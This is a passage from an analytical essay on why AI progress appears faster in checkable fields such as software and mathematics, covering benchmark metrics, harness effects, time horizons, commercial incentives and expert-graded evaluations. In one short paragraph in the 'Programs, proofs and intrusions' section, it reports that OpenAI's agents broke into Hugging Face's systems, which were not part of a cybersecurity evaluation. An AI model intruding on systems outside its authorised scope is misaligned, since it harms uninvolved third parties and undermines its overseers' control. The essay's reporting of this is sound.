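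Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent. A coding agent can also run its program, see an error and fix it. If it fixes half its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95% and its success rate on the whole task triples. That would be a real advantage of checkable work, and changing the scoring rule wouldn't remove it.

Critics have questioned whether the smoother measures are better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong digits gives nearly full credit to a sum that is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth (lower is better). On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same option scores about 1.5,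 while one that divides its confidence equally scores a much better 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions. The same paper reports a tipping point on two sets of exam-style questions even under continuous measures.

Other evidence comes from studies of models during training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different random starting points still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at about the same point in training. These models were small, so the results show that sudden changes can happen, but not how often they explain gains in commercial products.

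The debate was not fully settled by November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which reflect a real change inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, different prompts and tasks of similar difficulty before calling it emergence.

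Human judges can have the opposite effect and make differences look small. On the website Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives a ranking for late November 2026 in which the top model was 45 points above the 30th for general use and 185 points above it for building web pages. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would win about 56% of votes against the 30th model in general use and about 74% in web development. Models may really differ less in ordinary conversation. But voters who can't easily tell a better answer from a worse one would produce the same result, just as unreliable judges of legal memos shrink a 60% win rate to 54%.

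### Saturation in mathematics

A benchmark also becomes less informative once models can solve nearly all of its problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%, according to a September 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

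The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, as its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Some early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the test, but there were too few errors to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

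The chart barely shows any improvement after that point. A model that fails on 0.1% of such problems is ten times as reliable as one that fails on 1%. But on 43 problems, the first would have about a 96% chance of a perfect score and the second about a 65% chance, so they would usually tie. Someone who followed only this chart would see progress in mathematics stop in September 2026, even if models kept improving.

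Saturation is therefore evidence against the idea that tests always make checkable fields look further ahead. Once a test is saturated, though, those fields have an advantage, because people know how to build a harder one. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two of its staff discuss newer benchmarks in both fields, one made up of unsolved research problems in mathematics and the other of long coding tasks.

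### One model, two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, and ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear example. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores reflect how many actions a model needs compared with people, not just the share of games it finishes.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

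| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the harnesses' scores differed by 35.9 points, and the higher-scoring run cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher with no extra reasoning than at maximum effort with the standard harness.

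OpenAI had found a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. The model had to work the game out again each time with less and less of the record. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra support its diagnosis.

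Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this mistake. With the standard harness for both models, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain but 37 points smaller than the one in the headlines.

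Neither harness measures the model's "true" ability. ARC Prize regards the standard version as the fair way to compare companies' models, and expects a future general AI to succeed with it. A customer who uses a product that keeps its reasoning may learn more from the other score. The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

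Developers improve a harness largely by trial and error, which is much easier when they can score each version within hours. In fields without such scores, they may not discover that a setting is making the model perform worse. Some of the apparent lead in checkable work could therefore come from better-tuned harnesses around the same model.

### Programs, proofs and intrusions

Jarred Sumner's translation of Bun is hard to dismiss as an effect of measurement, because people can run the resulting program. In mathematics, OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and mathematicians can examine a proof without trusting any benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR reported the following month. Hugging Face's systems were not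 part of the test, and no scoring rule or choice of harness could have turned a failed break-in into a successful one.

These cases show that progress in software and mathematics isn't confined to charts. They don't show how far those fields are ahead of others, because they cover only some kinds of work. They were also easy to notice for the same reason that benchmarks in these fields are easy to build, which is that people can check whether a program runs, a proof holds up or an intruder gets in. If a model became equally good at advising a divorcing couple or running a school, no single event might make the improvement obvious.

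But the lack of a good measure in other fields is not evidence of hidden progress, and anyone who believes that models are improving as quickly there still has to find a way to show it. One option is to ask people whether they would use what a model produces. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher forecasts when AI will be able to do parts of his own work, counting a task as complete only if the product is "good enough for me to want to use it in practice". This standard could apply to almost any job, although it depends on one person's judgment. The first task on his list is to rebuild the web interface for an economic model, which is software.

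## The view that data, money and users put software first and other fields will follow

People who build language models write software every day, so they quickly notice when a model gets better or worse at it. They would notice even if programs were as hard to check as legal memos. Software has several other advantages that don't depend on how easily programs can be checked. People who stress these advantages usually expect other fields to catch up once AI companies give those fields the same attention.

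### Software's other advantages

Programmers publish a great deal of their work, along with a record of how they made it. A public project typically keeps earlier versions of its code, bug reports, discussions of how to fix the bugs, and the fixes that the maintainers accepted. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from such records. Courts publish judgments, but law firms rarely publish the drafts of a contract or a partner's comments on them. A model can therefore learn from many examples of people fixing programs, but few of people improving legal documents. This advantage in data overlaps with the advantage of being easy to check, because public projects often include their tests.

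A program is also text, which is what a language model produces. That alone can't explain why progress shows first in software, because plenty of other work happens on computers, including most management work by Wang and colleagues' estimate. The computer may hold a manager's email without any record of the reasons for it.

Mistakes do little harm while a program is still in development. Programmers keep old versions, so if Sumner's translation of Bun had failed, he could have gone on using the original. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline can't undo the mistake that way. Programmers can therefore let an agent try things before they fully trust it. This protection weakens once a program is in use, because restoring the old code doesn't undo a leak of customer data.

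AI companies also test their models on their own work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus describes the company as one of the heaviest users of its own technology. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that since April 2026 the company's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, though Infobae points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and that Anthropic admits no third party has verified several of its operating figures. Even so, its engineers clearly see many of Claude's programming mistakes at first hand, and would see far fewer of its mistakes in pharmacy.

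### Users, customers and AI research

Programmers are heavily over-represented among Claude's users as well. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that people in computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of its survey respondents, comparable to their share of Claude usage. Anthropic puts their share of US employment at 4%. Wang and colleagues put it higher, but the gap is large with either figure.

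Code and other technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, while reports, presentations and other written documents made up about a third. These figures exclude Claude Code, where programmers increasingly work. In the previous edition, based on data from February, coding was still the top use at 35%, according to The Decoder. All of these figures cover only Claude, and they may exaggerate coding's share of AI use in general because Anthropic has concentrated on coding.

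People who code with Claude also tend to use a better model. People used Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

Businesses are willing to pay for technical work. Karpathy gives this business value as one reason the companies focus on it, and Anthropic's prospectus offers some indirect support. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that non-coding users of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, average less than $75 a month in spending. At that rate, an organisation would need more than 110 of them to spend $100,000 in a year. Anthropic has 11,900 customers above $100,000, so a large part of their spending probably goes on coding or on building Claude into their own products.

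Better coding also helps an AI company build its next model, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads this as the company's core business plan, and as something Anthropic believes it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. In a passage that Rai quotes, the company says that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from effectively nothing at the start of 2026.

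This gives a company reason to favour coding even if lawyers would pay just as much, because a better legal model does little to speed up AI research. But Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, when software was already well ahead, so the plans in it are better evidence of why the company keeps investing in coding than of why software took the lead.

### The forecast that other professions are next

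The best-known version of the forecast is *Something big is happening in AI*, a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. Shumer (2026) describes telling a model what app he wants, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to finished work that needs no corrections. He writes that over the past year people in technology have watched AI go from "helpful tool" to "does my job better than I do", and that people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and several other fields are about to have the same experience. He reports that the people building the systems expect this within "one to five years", and that some expect it sooner.

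Shumer allows that AI will take longer to reach some jobs, such as those that depend on trust built over years, physical presence or a licensed person's signature. He thinks these requirements will delay the change but not permanently prevent it.

His main argument is that AI is a general substitute for mental work and "gets better at everything simultaneously". He then has to explain why programmers noticed first. Perhaps models improve at the same pace everywhere, but became useful in software sooner because they started from a higher level there or because mistakes do less harm. Other fields would then be a few years behind, as he says. If models improve faster in software, the gap could keep growing.

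His own example suggests that being able to check the work matters. Before the model reports that the app is ready, it opens the app, clicks the buttons, tests the features and fixes any problems it finds. A model can't run a similar test to find out whether a contract will hold up in court.

For fields outside software, Shumer relies mostly on the managing partner of a large law firm, who finds that AI becomes significantly more capable at his work every couple of months. The partner is an expert, but he is only one person, and an enthusiast who spends hours a day using AI.

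In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón puts the readership of Shumer's essay at over 70 million and objects that its evidence is almost entirely personal. He adds that markets, regulation, purchasing rules and legal liability all affect how quickly organisations adopt AI. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agree that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but call his other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón's objection about adoption is weaker than his objection about evidence, because Shumer also expects the effects to take time to spread through the economy, and the two could disagree about when a hospital will use models while agreeing about what the models can do.

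Anthropic has since published better evidence than an anecdote. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the company could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. As agents spread, the company produced more code per person, but it also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. The researchers followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

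These figures count work done, though, and a legal department can process more contracts by reading them less carefully. Sales may have risen partly because demand for Claude was growing fast. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If they don't read it all, its quality is hard to judge.

Many Claude users share Shumer's expectation of broad progress. Anthropic asked about 9,700 of them how much of their work AI could do now and how much it would be able to do in a year. People in occupations where Claude was already doing a lot, such as software engineering, expected AI to take on about the same additional share of their tasks as people in other occupations, such as construction management. These are predictions from people who chose to use Claude, so they can't confirm the forecast.

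### One ability or many?

Benchmark rankings give statistical support to the idea that models improve at everything together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as its rank on another coding test.

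This agreement led Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and uses the same kind of curve as METR's time horizon:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The predicted score is 88% if α × (C − D) is 2, and 12% if it is −2. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. This allows comparisons between two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks.

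The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Neither the correlations nor the index can show that other fields are improving as fast as software. Suppose five successive models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on a coding test, and 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 on a legal test. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the coding score rose 15 times as much. It would still be 1 if their developer had trained the two abilities separately. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases tend to correlate strongly, because models far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test.

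Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for software and mathematics, but it scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Epoch AI's documentation, *Domain-specific ECI*, therefore warns against using them to compare long-term progress between fields. The general index leaves out benchmarks that rank models by people's preferences. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says the general index measures a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, which may differ a good deal from capability.

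*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 90% of the variation for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists typically find in people's test scores.

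Krakauer also found that the general factor weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. One would expect this if the new training helped with some tasks much more than others. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

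Even a strong general factor may summarise the scores without causing them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

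The "Claudiness" in the title is a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. Models that show it are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that show it most are all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as modest evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and, without a separate investment in mathematics, its models did not become exceptional at it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* found the same imbalance but noted that it might be shrinking, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index in mathematics. Anthropic may have worked on mathematics, or improvements in other areas may have improved it too.

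Mathematics also stands out in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which compared models' performance across exam subjects. Most subjects were close to one general direction, while college mathematics, high school mathematics and physics differed from it most clearly.

Shumer's forecast could still come true in the contingent world, but AI companies would have to pay for progress in each profession. They would do so only while they could afford it and expected a return.

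### Hanson's objection

In November 2026 the economist Robin Hanson challenged the idea that gains in mathematics and coding will spread. He argued that a country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world, because there is too little demand for it and better mathematics does too little for productivity in other professions. The country might still do well to train all its students in mathematics and give the best ones its most important jobs, he said, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well.

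A mathematics exam can pick out people who would make good engineers without making them any better at engineering. Similarly, models that score well in mathematics may also score well elsewhere because their makers had more computing power and better data, and more mathematics training might not raise the other scores at all.

Hanson bets that people differ in intelligence mainly because some have better brain hardware, and that there are few general tricks to learn. If so, an AI that became extraordinarily good at mathematics and coding would not learn most other jobs much faster. He expects even rapid self-improvement in those two fields to take decades to greatly affect the whole economy.

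His economic evidence is weaker. He says that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, but according to thezvi, Anthropic's grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. He also expects programmers' total wages to rise if AI makes them much more productive, and he sees no noticeable increase. But many companies revise pay and hiring plans only once a year, and total wages could fall if customers wanted only a little more software at the lower price.

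Companies can also address Hanson's objection by training models directly on other jobs. His argument is a much bigger problem for people who expect progress to spread by itself than for those who expect AI companies to move from one profitable field to the next.

### What each explanation predicts

Software is a poor test of the three explanations because it is all of checkable, well measured and profitable. The table separates checkability from commercial value. It uses the bold version of the measurement explanation, in which models improve about equally at everything, because the cautious version makes no prediction about ability.

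| Kind of work | If training on checkable work matters most | If measurement creates the gap | If data, money and users matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, large market: software | Fast progress | Ordinary progress that looks fast | Fast progress, and the earliest |
| Checkable, small market: mathematics | Fast progress | Ordinary progress that looks fast | Slow progress, unless gains spread from software |
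| Hard to check, large market: legal advice | Slow progress until someone finds a good check | Ordinary progress that few people can see | Fast progress once companies turn to it |
| Hard to check, small market: poetry | Slow progress | Ordinary progress that few people can see | Slow progress |

Mathematics is the best field for telling the training explanation apart from the commercial one, because few businesses need research mathematics. Models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier to solving nearly all of it in 14 months, which is hard to explain by customer demand.

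The Claude models were strong at coding but comparatively weak at mathematics, which is evidence against one defence of the commercial explanation, that gains spread from software to other fields. A better defence is that AI companies have other reasons to work on mathematics. It has plenty of published problems with solutions, many AI researchers enjoy it, and a famous proof is good publicity. However, that publicity depends on people being able to check the proof, since they would simply dispute a claim they couldn't check, such as having written the year's best poem.

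Claude's uneven record is also a problem for the training explanation if that explanation relies on checkability alone. Mathematics is at least as checkable as software, yet Anthropic's models did better at software, where the company concentrated its effort. The two explanations work better together. Checkability makes fast progress possible, and investment determines which checkable field progresses first.

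Rapid progress in mathematics doesn't rule out the measurement explanation, because models may have improved just as quickly at poetry without anyone measuring it. Legal advice is a better test because the three explanations lead to different predictions about it. Lawyers' high fees give AI companies a strong reason to invest in legal work. If models kept improving slowly at it despite heavy investment and careful grading, the most likely cause would be the difficulty of checking the work.

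## Whether progress is slower where answers are hard to check

A model can be much worse at legal memos than at programming and still be improving equally fast at both. People often support claims about how fast a model is improving with evidence about how good it is now, which is much easier to collect.

The difference matters for forecasts. If two fields improve at the same rate, the weaker one is behind by a fixed amount of time. With time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, that delay is

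lag = log₂(ratio of the two horizons) × doubling time

Suppose the horizon is 64 times longer in software than in another field, and both horizons double every four months. The other field is six doublings behind, so it will reach software's current horizon in two years. If its horizon instead doubles every 20 months, that will take ten years, and after two years software's horizon will be about 1,800 times longer than the other field's.

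### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR compared rates of progress across several fields in July 2025. It took published scores on nine benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and worked out the horizon that would produce those scores. Some of the human times are rough. Thomas Kwa timed himself on competition mathematics questions, and for programming puzzles he used his approximate times from practising for job interviews. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

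In software, competition mathematics and science questions, horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On tasks where a model operates a desktop or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, which put computer use roughly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about once every 20 months.

A checker is evidently not enough to make a model good at a task. A program can check whether an agent using a computer changed the right setting or booked the right flight, yet models were far worse at these tasks than at programming. Part of the reason was inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page as text, so clicking can't be the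 whole explanation. The rate of improvement fits the training explanation better than the scores themselves do, because computer use was reaching software's earlier results about as fast as software was improving.

The Tesla figure is harder to interpret. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, averaging one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers therefore has a horizon of 69 minutes. The data come from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the system only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. A takeover is a fairly clear sign of failure, so progress here is probably slow more because dangerous situations are rare and cars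 can't crash a thousand times for practice than because people disagree about what good driving is.

A program or a simple count could score everything in this comparison, so none of this shows whether progress is slower on work that is hard to check. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and therefore easy to train on, and that the main skills of managers and nurses hardly appear in them. It did not know whether models were behind on real tasks by a constant factor or were also improving at them more slowly.

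Kwa and colleagues looked for a difference in the rate of progress by rating each of their software tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as unclear feedback or a situation that changes while the agent acts. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as quickly on them as on the others. This is some evidence that messiness lowers performance by a constant factor rather than slowing progress, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR says such scoring tends to "reduce task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*).

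### How steady the rates are

Comparing fields requires a reasonably reliable rate of progress for each, and even the rate for software depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored worse on the new suite and recent ones scored better. This happened even though the two suites shared many tasks. If changing some of the software tasks can shift the rate this much, a somewhat slower rate in law, measured on completely different tasks, would be weak evidence that progress there is slower.

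Estimates for individual models are uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. That range spans nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up after reasoning models arrived. It found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up in the same way. There was no clear acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools and that a program can also score. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on working without tools, though it also had only about a year of earlier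 data, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. If that explanation is right, progress speeds up only on tasks that companies train for, and they don't necessarily train for a task just because it is easy to check.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, included work that no program can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on skills that matter for AI research. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR needed longer tasks because the January suite had only 31 of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five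 of those.

The time horizon on the new suite doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), so it grows about tenfold in a year. This doubling time is between the two recent ones from January, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so progress on the checkable part was as fast as before.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The quality of a design is hard to verify for the reasons given in the measurement explanation. A good evaluation measures something that matters, resists cheating and separates strong models from weak ones, and a researcher can't be sure that a new one does all this until people have used it for a while.

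Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, METR's graded wording is more informative about the rate of progress. If designs are scored only as useful or not useful, models fail in both years and appear to have made no progress, just as all-or-nothing scoring of a 20-step task hides early gains.

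In the other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy has no answer key, so the models' scores can only be compared with human judgment. A model that disagrees with the human scores may be a poor judge of arguments, or it may be applying different standards. Averaging many philosophers' scores would reduce the effect of individual taste, but not the effect of shared assumptions.

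Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for criticising AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

His caution is justified. In METR's results, models do worse on judgment tasks than on programming, but within a year they improved on judgment tasks from clearly below a standard to slightly above it. Nobody can say whether that improvement is larger or smaller than a tenfold increase in the time horizon, because the two scales have no common unit.

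### Choosing a question and designing a study

In political science, the harder-to-check part of a researcher's job can also be separated from the rest. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, which compares models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

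A reviewer can often spot a flaw in a study's design immediately, such as a comparison between two groups that differed from the start. It may take years to see whether the question was worth asking, and scholars may still disagree then. The training explanation therefore predicts this result. Another possible reason is that a published study depends on the data and methods available at the time, so a model with newer methods may find it easier to improve on the study's design than on its question.

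Progress has seemed fast to Hall. In January 2026 he had a model collect data, run analyses and write up the results, and announced that AI was coming for the empirical social sciences "like a freight train". By November the same task felt almost trivial to him. Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis of how well AI can direct its own research, which places AI above a human expert baseline and estimates that the ability has doubled every three months since the end of 2025. If that is correct, at least one measure of research judgment is growing as fast as the software horizon. But the claim depends heavily on what "doubled" means for judgment, and models mostly chose poor questions on SnyderBench, which suggests that models that do well on one test of research taste may do badly on another.

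### OpenAI's records of real research tasks

The tasks OpenAI's researchers give to agents are an unusual source of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, breaks down how often the agents succeed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for broader categories between August and October, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more kinds of task. The rough assessments in the last column below are not OpenAI's.

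| Work | Estimated success | Could a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly, since a missed fault often shows up later |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Sometimes, if the researcher can try the answer |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% | Rarely |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% | Partly |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% | Mostly |
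| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly, since a run starts correctly or fails |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly, since it may run and still test the wrong thing |
| Code for running and serving models | 25% | Mostly, since programs can measure output and speed |

In the table, agents generally succeeded less often at work that is easier to check. Code that runs a finished model for users is about as easy to check as any work, because a program can compare its output with the old version's and time both. Agents succeeded at it a quarter of the time. They succeeded at communication, such as reporting findings and status, more than two thirds of the time.

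One likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, and a small error anywhere can make the whole attempt fail, while a status update is still usable if it contains a clumsy sentence.

The way OpenAI estimated success may also raise the reported rate for communication tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, explains that an AI agent classified the outcome of each task. The estimates covered only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground truth, and the graphs leave out uncertain outcomes. If OpenAI kept this method in November, the effect would be largest for work that is hard to check. Suppose agents do 100 communication tasks and the outcome is clear in 50. If 35 of those 50 succeed, the reported rate is 70%. If only 15 of the other 50 succeed, the true rate is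 50%, but readers couldn't tell this from the published figure.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over easy emails but difficult engineering work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the improvement over time. The table is therefore weak evidence that agents are better at communication than at engineering, though it is still good evidence against the simple claim that agents do well wherever a program can check their work.

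The November report gives an overall rate of improvement, though the breakdown doesn't show which kinds of work are improving fastest. From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by 2.0 in March and by 1.6 in October, close to the 1.8 that METR found on its own tasks. Over the same period, the odds rose 2.9 times for the shorter tasks and 3.6 times for the longer ones. If each doubling of length divides the odds by 1.8, the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate doubled roughly twice in seven months, or once every three to four months.

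That is about as fast as on METR's new suite, although the level is far lower. By the same arithmetic, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks was between two and three hours in October. The calculation treats the change in success as a change in ability, which OpenAI warns against. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds much slower growth when he requires 80% success. Still, these tasks are real work and messier than a benchmark, and models are well behind on them but may not be falling further behind.

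Deciding what to try is the hardest part of research to check. In September, very little of the text that agents produced for OpenAI's researchers was high-level planning. The researchers said that people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and that models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to people.

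Two model releases are too few to measure a rate, and people aren't reliable judges of where their ideas came from. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Work graded by experts

OpenAI's GDPval comes closer to measuring progress on hard-to-verify tasks. Experienced professionals from the occupations it covers wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. A model gets the same instructions and reference files and must produce work such as a presentation, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Experts then compare the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which they rate its work at least as good.

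In the first results, from September 2025, experts rated GPT-4o's work at least equal to a professional's about 12% of the time. For GPT-5, released 15 months after GPT-4o, the figure was about 39%. That is not slow progress, but comparing it with progress in software requires a common unit, such as odds. The odds of a model's work getting that rating rose by a factor of between four and five. Between the same two models, METR's horizon on its original suite rose from about 9 minutes to 138. That is nearly four doublings, which would multiply the odds of success on a software task of fixed length by about ten.

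On these figures, expert-graded work improved quickly but less than software did. Part of the difference may arise because the graders often disagreed, which pulls every score towards the middle. The true change in the odds was therefore probably larger than the measured one. The scores also count ties as successes, and treating ties differently would change the ratio. All the tasks in GDPval came with full instructions, so it did not test how well models find out what somebody wants, which is part of office work.

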